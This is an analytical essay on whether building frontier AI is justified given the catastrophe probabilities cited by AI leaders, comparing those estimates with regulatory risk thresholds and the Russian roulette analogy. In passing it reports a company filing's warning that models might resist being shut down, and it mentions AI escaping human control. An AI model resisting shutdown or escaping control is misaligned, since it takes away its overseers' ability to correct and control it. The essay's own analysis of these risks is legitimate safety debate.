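# Is it defensible to keep building frontier AI at the catastrophe probabilities its own leaders cite?

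## What AI leaders have said about the chance of catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these companies' leaders and employees, and some of the scientists who founded the field, have said publicly that AI may cause a catastrophe. Several have given a probability, and the best-known figures range from 10% to 25%. The companies are still building these systems, and whether that is morally justified depends on what the figures mean, what would happen if one or all of the companies stopped, and when it is acceptable to put people at risk without their consent.

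Some of the warnings from AI leaders don't include a probability. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The blog Astral Codex Ten has quoted this remark alongside similar ones by his rivals. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement, also without a probability, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

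### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a thread on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI smarter than the sharpest human minds, which does not exist yet. Self-improving AI does the research needed to build its own more capable successors, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement.

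Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered him the next day. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their builders intend. CBS News quoted his post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In a second post, which the Hindustan Times quoted in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he said he considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

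Coxon, who had worked on making models more capable, and Hubinger, whose job is to make them safe, agreed about the danger. Coxon left Anthropic, while Hubinger spoke as a current employee. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who leads work on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, wrote that developers believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times, quoted him: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

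Coxon's thread drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and a question that had mostly stayed inside the field reached the general public. Coxon wrote that people usually reply, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" His explanation was that Anthropic trusts no one else to act responsibly. That may explain why Anthropic keeps building AI, but deciding whether it excuses doing so has to start from what AI leaders actually claimed.

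### The estimates

People in the field call a figure like Hubinger's a p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use the term to mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Below, a *catastrophe estimate* means a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, whichever of these the person has in mind. *Extinction* means only the death of all humans.

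Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the most quoted number of any chief executive at an Axios conference in September 2025, and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* recorded both halves of it: a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance of a very good result. Lower down the hierarchy, the non-profit Palisade Research has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reported two of their figures. The estimates differ in kind as well as in size:

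| Speaker and role | Date | Words or figure | Outcome | Time span and conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | before September 2025 | 10% to 25% | a catastrophic outcome | none given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no time span; he stressed that human choices affect the result | Axios, Mint |
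| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI | cited in September 2026 | "as high as 20%"; "around 20%" (Axios' words) | extinction in one article, p(doom) in the other | none given | Axios, Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning | after leaving Google in 2023 | "between 10% and 50% chance" | the destruction of humanity | none given | Astral Codex Ten |
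| Geoffrey Hinton | cited in September 2026 | 10% to 20% | extinction | none given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | 9 September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | ten years; his worry is future superintelligence | CBS News, Hindustan Times |
| Neel Nanda, researcher at Google DeepMind | 2026 | at least 10% | extinction | none given | SMARTmania |
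| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | about half, like a coin toss | extinction | none given | SMARTmania |
| Yann LeCun, pioneer of deep learning and founder of AMI Labs | cited in September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) | none given | Axios |

Estimates from outside the companies vary even more. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about the risks, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Klainerman, at the other end, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible because, in his view, nothing built so far comes close to a machine that can keep improving itself without human help.

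Palisade's interviews are a poor guide to how common high estimates are. The organisation approached people through its own contacts and says the sample is not representative, with members of safety teams heavily over-represented. Nanda's answer is still useful because he described his own figure as absurdly high.

### What the figures measure

Amodei's 25% is his probability that things go "really, really badly", which is broader than the probability that everyone dies, though it is often repeated as if it meant that. Mint interprets the phrase as covering scenarios that destabilise society, threaten humanity's existence or involve severe misuse of AI. A world in which AI has wrecked institutions, or in which one state has used it against another, could count even if almost everybody were still alive. His probabilities for good and bad outcomes also add up to exactly 100%, which leaves no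 room for a middling future. That looks more like a rough division of hopes and fears than a worked-out forecast, so it would be a mistake to average the 25% with anyone else's number or subtract it from one.

Hubinger's claim is much narrower. He means literal extinction within ten years, and ">10%" is a floor, so his best guess could be 11% or 30%. He was speaking for himself ("I personally think"). Anthropic's own risk assessment of August 2026, which International Business Times summarised, covers the company's models and finds a low risk that they lead to catastrophic harm, though with less confidence than before. Hubinger accepts that assessment, and he can consistently hold that today's systems are fairly safe and that their successors may not be. Nobody can therefore refute his estimate by pointing to the good behaviour of current models, or support it by citing the company's reports.

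Hubinger's 10% includes the possibility that superintelligence does not arrive within the decade. If he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then, and if nearly all the danger came from it, his estimate would imply a chance of more than 20% that superintelligence kills everyone once it exists. He does not give that breakdown in these posts. But a company deciding whether to build superintelligence would want to know the risk once it exists, and for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, that risk is higher than the overall estimate.

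Other entries are less precise. One Axios article puts Musk's estimate at "as high as" 20%, which is an upper limit, and another puts it at "around" 20%, which is a best guess. Hinton narrowed his range from 10–50% to 10–20% at some point after he left Google, and he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun gave a comparison with nuclear war instead of a percentage, so turning his view into a number requires first estimating how likely nuclear war is. Coxon gave no probability. He wrote that the people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is about four years away, not ten.

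None of these forecasts is tied to a specific policy, either. Someone who says 20% may be assuming that governments will eventually step in, in which case the risk of continuing at the present speed would be higher than 20%. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, stated a condition but gave no number. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if people build it "without more robust alignment", as Axios quoted him.

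### What researchers in general think

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI was designed to measure how common such views are among people who know the technology, which quotations from prominent people can't show. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group behind it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 round of a survey, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which reused the data, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered this general version. The mean is higher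 because some respondents gave very high answers; the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Results varied with the wording of the question. Grace and her colleagues reported in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2025) that the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction was 38% on one wording and 51% on another.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, during the argument Coxon had set off. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported them in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies (about 10%). It kept 1,580 respondents after removing those it had invited by mistake.

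| | 2023 round | December 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on wording | 51%, three wordings pooled |
| Share giving at least 25% | | 26%, three wordings pooled |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only two percentage points, and the pooled share of respondents who gave 10% or more is at the top of the earlier range. So opinion seems to have moved towards concern, but by less than the doubling suggests. With a 10% response rate, people who were worried or annoyed may have been more likely to answer than the rest. The survey team thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team drew names. The answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

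Hubinger's 10% is more pessimistic than the researchers' 10%, because it covers a narrower outcome and a shorter period. The survey question has no time limit, and it includes permanent disempowerment, a future in which people survive but no longer have any say over what happens to them. The typical respondent in December 2024 thought it would take until 2042, six years after Hubinger's decade ends, for there to be an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

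The researchers also disagree about what to do. When asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, because a person can believe there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry about something else most of the time.

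Kauk also asked 241 language models the general question. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the human median, and their answers varied far less than people's did. He thinks the models' answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, in which case their agreement adds no evidence about the risk itself.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to the investment. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages deal with risk. In it, Anthropic states that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that Anthropic says the danger arises if developers build and operate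 such systems without enough safeguards and oversight, and particularly if someone misuses, copies or weaponises them. Anthropic also warns that models might resist being shut down, and that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

Reuters saw an unpublished draft of Anthropic's IPO filing in September. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) carries the Reuters account, in which Anthropic admits that its own development of advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm".

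Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from later lawsuits, and a long list is normal, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News. Still, Reuters found that few if any public companies had ever warned that their technology might cause human extinction, and SpaceX used only 38 pages for its risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic plays the danger down in the document, mentioning existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, without saying who would cause it. Much of the harm described in the quoted passages is to the business, such as damage to its reputation or new regulation. None of those passages gives a probability, so the prospectus does not make Amodei's 25% or Hubinger's 10% a company estimate. But it does make it hard for Anthropic to argue later that it had not considered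 the possibility of catastrophe.

### Annual, total and marginal risk

Estimates over different periods need a common unit before anyone can compare them with each other or with the limits that regulators set for other dangers. The usual one is *annual risk*, the chance of the event in a single year. If the probability over *T* years is *P*, and the chance is the same every year, then the annual risk *r* is

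r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

Hubinger's 10% over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year. Amodei gave no period for his 25%, so any annual figure for him depends on an assumed one. It is 2.8% a year over ten years, just under 1% over thirty, and roughly 0.4% over seventy-five. These annual figures also assume, for convenience, that the chance is the same every year. If the danger comes from superintelligence, the risk is low until such a system exists and may then be very high for a short while.

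A second distinction is between total and marginal risk. All the estimates above are of *total risk*, the probability of catastrophe from everyone's AI development combined. A single company's choice changes only part of that. Its *marginal risk* is the amount its participation adds to the total or takes away from it. Suppose the total risk is 10% with a certain company in the race. If the risk would be 9% without that company, its presence adds one percentage point. If its departure would leave the field to more careless rivals and raise the risk to 11%, its presence takes one point away. The warning that Anthropic's development may increase the harm its own models do is compatible with both cases, since it doesn't cover what other companies' models would have done instead. Nanda reasons about his own job in terms of marginal risk. He told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if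 he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks.

### Three decisions to justify

*Frontier development* is the training and deployment of systems more capable than any that exist, and *proceeding* means continuing it at roughly the present pace. The alternatives to proceeding include slowing down, pausing, and giving up AI for good. People who argue about whether proceeding is justified often have different decision-makers in mind, and the calculation differs for each.

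If Anthropic stopped building frontier AI tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and others would presumably continue, and most of the 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe would remain. On a view that considers only consequences, Anthropic has to justify only the risk it adds. On other views, what a company itself does also matters, regardless of what its rivals would have done.

Whether the industry may proceed depends on a comparison with a world in which all the frontier companies stop or slow down together, so nearly all of the total risk is at stake. Showing that a single company may continue does not show that the industry may. Each of five companies might truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change almost nothing, even though the five together expose everyone alive to a one-in-ten chance of death.

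A government deciding whether to allow frontier AI development can bind every developer in its territory at once, which no company can do. It also has duties to the people at risk that a company does not. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee, told Palisade that he had left because AI development needs real government oversight. But no government controls every developer in the world. A state that stops its own companies while another state's companies continue is in much the same position as a single firm that leaves the race, and it has to consider how its restraint would affect the total risk.

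## The case that the risk exceeds any accepted safety threshold

Regulators have long set a *risk threshold* for aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, a probability of a given harm above which an activity may not go ahead. One argument against continuing to build frontier AI is that the same practice should apply to it. Societies cap the risk of accidents that would kill dozens or hundreds of people, and extinction would be incomparably worse, so it deserves a stricter cap. AI leaders' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are far above every cap anyone has proposed. On this argument, it is therefore impermissible to proceed until the risk comes down.

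Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Part of the argument's appeal is that it needs little philosophy, since people who disagree about how much future generations matter can still agree that extinction is worse than a plane crash.

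The best-known advocate of this position is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that companies slow the pace of development, Russell compared this to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he called for "a barrier across the track" that a developer could cross only after demonstrating that its system was safe. Makers of aeroplanes and medicines already work under such a rule. Once a developer had met this condition, it could go as fast as it liked. Applying the rule requires deciding how safe a system must be.

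### What regulators tolerate

American aviation guidance limits the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). At that rate, someone who flew continuously for a year would face about a 1 in 114,000 chance of such a failure.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes risk limits for industry in general. It developed its approach for nuclear power in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and extended it to other hazards in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. The HSE considers a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable", because people run risks of that size when they use gas or electricity. It considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable for a member of the public. Between these limits, a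 company may go ahead if it keeps the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The engineering consultancy Risktec says these figures are the international norm for hazardous industries.

The limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. For the public it is 1 in 10,000, because someone else imposes the risk on them. People accept far more risk when they choose it. By HSE's figures, five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a 1 in 100 chance of death each year.

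HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many victims. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. After improvements to the plants, ministers judged the danger to the surrounding population just tolerable.

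In practice, risks rarely reach these limits. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, and even in mining and quarrying a worker's risk was only about 1 in 14,600. Public concern also leads regulators to demand more than the limits require. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is therefore the highest that British regulators would consider, and they normally deal with risks far below it.

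### Where the proposed extinction limits come from

In a 2025 interview with Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Russell reasoned that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), a third-party summary of a podcast he recorded that December, also treats one in 100 million as a yearly figure.

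His starting figure for the accepted risk of a nuclear meltdown varies. At a conference in Munich he put it at one in a million a year, as Koch reported in *Germansplaining*, and still arrived at one in 100 million for extinction, which he likened to the risk from an asteroid. The extinction figure is best read as a judgement about what would be reasonable, with the nuclear comparison as support.

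Russell's claims about how far AI exceeds the limit vary even more. He told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In Munich the factor was ten million, and in New Delhi it was "10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Dividing a probability over an unstated number of years, such as 10% or 50%, by a limit for a single year produces the larger factors, but it inflates the result. The range he gave Whitworth fits an estimate of 1% to 10% spread over a decade.

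The limit itself is lenient for a disaster of this size. It is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit Russell gave for a meltdown in the interview, although extinction would kill more than eight billion people. The limit in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and others, is even more lenient, at 0.001% per century, or about one in ten million a year. Scaling HSE's limit for accidents with many victims by the number of deaths gives a far lower figure. HSE's limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of 50 deaths, which amounts to an expected 0.01 deaths a year. For eight billion deaths, the same expected toll corresponds to a probability of about one in 800 billion a year. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so the calculation shows only the scale of the difference.

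A physicist arrived at an even lower limit during a dispute about particle colliders. Around 2000, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new machine on Long Island, might create a hypothetical form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One team of physicists used astronomical evidence to argue that the chance was below 2 in 100 million, which they considered reassuring enough. Adrian Kent disagreed in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). With six billion people alive, he argued, that bound only guarantees that the expected number of deaths is no more than 120. He estimated that a limit consistent with the rules that protect the public from radiation would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion, even if future generations counted for nothing. If they do count, he thought there was a respectable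 case for a limit many orders of magnitude lower again.

The collider ran anyway, and its defenders did not have to rely on the bound because they had theoretical reasons for thinking the disaster impossible. AI companies have no comparable theory about superintelligence.

### The Trinity test

Before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the heat might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, discussed the danger with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. In the usual retelling, he had decided to stop if the chance was higher than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Press reports from 2025, including News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling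 for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, give the calculated chance as "slightly less" than one in three million, which is one-ninth of three in a million.

A more serious reason for doubt than the garbled number is that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", he wrote. He may well be right about the physics, since a bomb either can ignite the air or cannot. But the people deciding whether to go ahead needed to know how confident they could be beforehand. Three of the project's physicists found ignition very unlikely. They still ended their report, dated 1946, by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

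Trinity is therefore poor evidence for any particular limit. If Compton's ceiling really was three in a million, a 10% estimate is about 33,000 times higher, and he applied that ceiling during a world war. Trinity is better evidence that people facing a small chance of ending the world had specialists study it before the test.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants AI companies to do the same. In 2025, he and three of his students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark thinks the companies should be responsible for calculating it rigorously, News Sniffer reports. The proposal as reported sets no maximum, so a company could comply by publishing a Compton constant of 30%. But a calculation exposes its assumptions, so outsiders can challenge them one at a time, which they can't do with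 an unexplained estimate of 10%.

### The size of the gap

The table spreads three catastrophe estimates evenly over ten years and divides the resulting annual risk by each yearly limit.

| Limit | 1% over ten years (0.10% a year) | 10% (1.05% a year) | 25% (2.84% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, death of a member of the public: 1 in 10,000 | 10 times too high | 105 times | 284 times |
| HSE, accident killing 50 or more: 1 in 5,000 | 5 times | 52 times | 142 times |
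| Russell, looser figure: 1 in 100 million | 100,000 times | 1 million times | 2.8 million times |
| Russell, stricter figure: 1 in a billion | 1 million times | 10 million times | 28 million times |
| Kent: 1 in a million billion | 1 trillion times | 10 trillion times | 28 trillion times |

The comparison with the limit for a single member of the public is the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the claim that extinction is especially bad. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. Hubinger's 10%, or 1.05% a year, is about a hundred times the limit. That is roughly the risk the weekend solo climber takes, and about the same as the average person's risk of dying from all other causes combined, which HSE puts at one in a hundred a year over a lifetime.

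Amodei's 25% covers more than extinction, so HSE's limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people is a better comparison. If the bad outcomes he has in mind would kill at least 50 people, his figure is more than 100 times what that limit allows over ten years.

Spread over 75 years instead of ten, a 10% risk comes to 0.14% a year, still 14 times the limit for a member of the public and 140,000 times Russell's looser limit. Errors in the estimates matter more for the comparison with the individual limit than for the comparison with Russell's. If Hubinger's number is a thousand times too high, the real chance of extinction over the decade is 0.01%, and each person's risk is about one in 100,000 a year. British regulators could tolerate that, but it is still a thousand times Russell's looser limit. The risk over ten years therefore exceeds the individual limit as long as the estimate is less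 than about a hundred times too high, and it exceeds Russell's limit even if the estimate is almost a million times too high.

### Do the limits carry over to AI?

Engineers reach figures like one in ten million by analysing how a system could fail, not by asking senior staff how worried they are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, which broke an accident down into smaller events such as component failures and human errors, gave each a probability, and combined them. That method only works if engineers can list the ways a system might fail. This is hard for frontier AI systems, which take on open-ended tasks, reach decisions by processes nobody can fully follow, and sometimes fail in ways that hide the error. The paper drew on a workshop with 22 experts and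 found no consensus on how to model such risks well. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls the catastrophe percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. If he is right, dividing Hubinger's 10% by a reactor limit compares a guess with a measured quantity.

But under HSE's framework, greater uncertainty calls for stricter precautions, particularly where the harm would be irreversible or would fall on future generations. Russell puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the risk of losing control is below the limit before releasing a system. A company that cannot calculate that risk fails this test. This version of the argument depends only on the claim that nobody has shown the risk to be low enough, not on anyone's p(doom).

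The rule is also very demanding. No one could prove that a radically new technology has less than a one in 100 million chance of ending humanity each year, if only because the proof would certainly have a higher chance than that of containing a mistake. Taken literally, the rule would probably have stopped the Trinity test, and perhaps the collider. HSE acknowledges that absolute limits can also push regulators into basing decisions on unrealistic worst cases. A sensible advocate would have to accept a much weaker standard of proof. How much weaker is a matter of judgement, but current estimates far exceed even a limit ten thousand times looser, which would be one in 10,000 a year.

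#### Benefits

Regulators consider an activity's benefits when they set its risk limits. HSE defines tolerating a risk as living with it to secure certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly. Russell also said in Munich that people accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. A limit for reactors therefore reflects the value of electricity. HSE notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more by powering lighting, life-support machines and the like. If advanced AI cured most diseases, it might deserve a looser limit than a power station. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated break-even probabilities of catastrophe far above any of these caps.

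But above the upper limit, HSE regards a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, on the principle that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. It allows an exception where there are "exceptional reasons" to keep an activity, and accepts that a society may tolerate more risk in war than in peace. AI companies could argue that theirs is an exceptional case, but they would have to convince others. HSE wrote in 1988 that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, with the best available technical advice, and that a society should settle such questions through public discussion and its representative institutions. No legislature has yet declared a 10% chance of extinction tolerable for the sake of AI's benefits.

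#### A single transition

A yearly risk limit suits a reactor because a reactor is dangerous for as long as it runs, but such a limit is a poor fit for superintelligence if most of the danger comes when it first arrives.

One alternative is to compare the whole risk with the total the yearly limit would allow over a long period. Someone who lives for 80 years at HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year runs a total risk of about 0.8%. A one-time 10% risk is about twelve times that lifetime total, rather than the hundred times given by the yearly comparison, and a 1% risk exceeds it by only about a quarter. At the low end of the estimates, then, the objection nearly defeats the argument from individual risk. It does little to weaken the argument from an extinction limit. At 1 in 100 million a year, a 10% chance of extinction would take about ten million years to accumulate, and *Homo sapiens*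 has existed for roughly 300,000.

#### Whose risk counts

Regulators usually apply a limit to one site or operator, whereas the catastrophe estimates are of total risk. If a company is responsible for one-hundredth of a 10% risk over ten years, it adds about 0.01% a year, which is HSE's upper limit for a member of the public and 10,000 times Russell's looser limit. A company whose presence reduces the total risk would meet any limit on added risk. The threshold argument therefore applies most directly to the industry as a whole, and to a government that lets the industry go ahead.

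### Thresholds in company policy

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who work on AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, favour risk thresholds. If a company fixes its limit in advance, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A stated limit also makes it more likely that someone acts on the results of a risk assessment, and it helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. But they argue that thresholds should inform decisions about AI without determining them.

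Koessler and colleagues argue that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and that AI's many uses, good and bad, complicate any single limit. They also argue that a binding limit would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on precautions and how to deal with uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make those choices.

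Under one proposal, a company first decides how much risk would be too much. It then works out which capabilities would take a model past that point, such as the ability to give terrorists serious help with a biological weapon, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. The company bases its everyday decisions on these *capability thresholds* because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster. As risk estimates improve, companies could rely on them more directly.

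The estimates are unreliable, which is a good reason for caution when a risk is close to the limit. If an estimate may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a company can't use it to determine whether the risk is just above or just below the limit. Unreliability is a weaker reason for caution when the gap is a factor of a million. The worry about incentives applies however large the gap is. If an employee's public estimate of 10% could shut down a laboratory, employees would soon stop giving estimates, and the public would lose one of its few indications of what the people building AI believe.

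At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they were free to define these thresholds by capabilities. Koessler and colleagues found that year that companies had defined thresholds by capabilities and did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The closest they found to a risk threshold was Google's 2018 promise to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which they called very vague.

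No leading company appears to have published a maximum acceptable probability of extinction since then. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment describes the risk from its models in words, as low. Earlier that year, Prothom Alo reports, the company dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. European rules do not set a number either. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, so that extinction would have its own limit.

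## The comparison with Russian roulette and the wrong of gambling with other people's lives

A safety threshold deals with the size of a danger, but Russell also objects to who creates the danger and who bears it. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Coxon made much the same charge in September when he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

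A revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills with a probability of 16.7%. That is within Amodei's range of 10% to 25% and Hinton's range of 10% to 20%. Hubinger's lowest estimate, 10%, corresponds to one bullet in ten chambers.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, noticed a similar split in the debate over nuclear power. Supporters stressed how small the risks were, while opponents objected to risking a disaster at all. He thinks the ethics of risk should pay more attention to the verb "to risk" than to the noun "risk", because it matters who takes a risk and who imposes it on someone else.

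### The bus, the aircraft and the revolver

Hinton uses a bus as his comparison instead of Russian roulette. In an October 2026 interview with the Guardian, he said that if people tell you there's a 10% chance the bus will crash, you don't get on, as Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) recounts. He explained that he gives numbers to make the point that the risk is serious, although nobody knows how serious.

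The bus comparison shows that a 10% risk is enough to deter a sensible person thinking only of herself. If anything, it understates the danger, since people often survive bus crashes and nobody survives extinction. But a bus passenger can choose not to board. Axios's Boeing comparison adds a company that knows about the danger and intends to take off anyway, though passengers who heard the announcement could still get off. Nobody can opt out of the risk from AI, and a farmer who has never used a chatbot would die along with everyone else. Russell's comparison captures this because the people at the other end of the gun have no say in whether it goes off.

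Russian roulette normally endangers only the player, but in Russell's version he points the revolver at everybody, himself included. AI developers would die in an extinction too, which is some evidence that they sincerely think the gamble is worthwhile. But sharing the risk doesn't give them the authority to take the gamble for others, just as risking his own life doesn't give a drunk driver the right to endanger other people.

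A weakness of all three comparisons is that the journey or the game has little value. A family fleeing a flood would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing if no other bus were coming. Russian roulette has no purpose beyond a thrill or a bet, whereas AI companies say they are trying to cure diseases and end poverty. Anyone who calls frontier development Russian roulette therefore assumes that those benefits don't justify the risk, or that there is a safer way to get them.

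The comparisons also make the odds seem more precise than anyone knows them to be, because a Russian roulette player can count the revolver's chambers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI developers use, has dismissed Hinton's 10% to 20% as unscientific and harmful, Infobae reports. Hinton has himself called such numbers wild guesses, but he told the BBC in September that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He answered Huang that there is no second chance if AI takes control.

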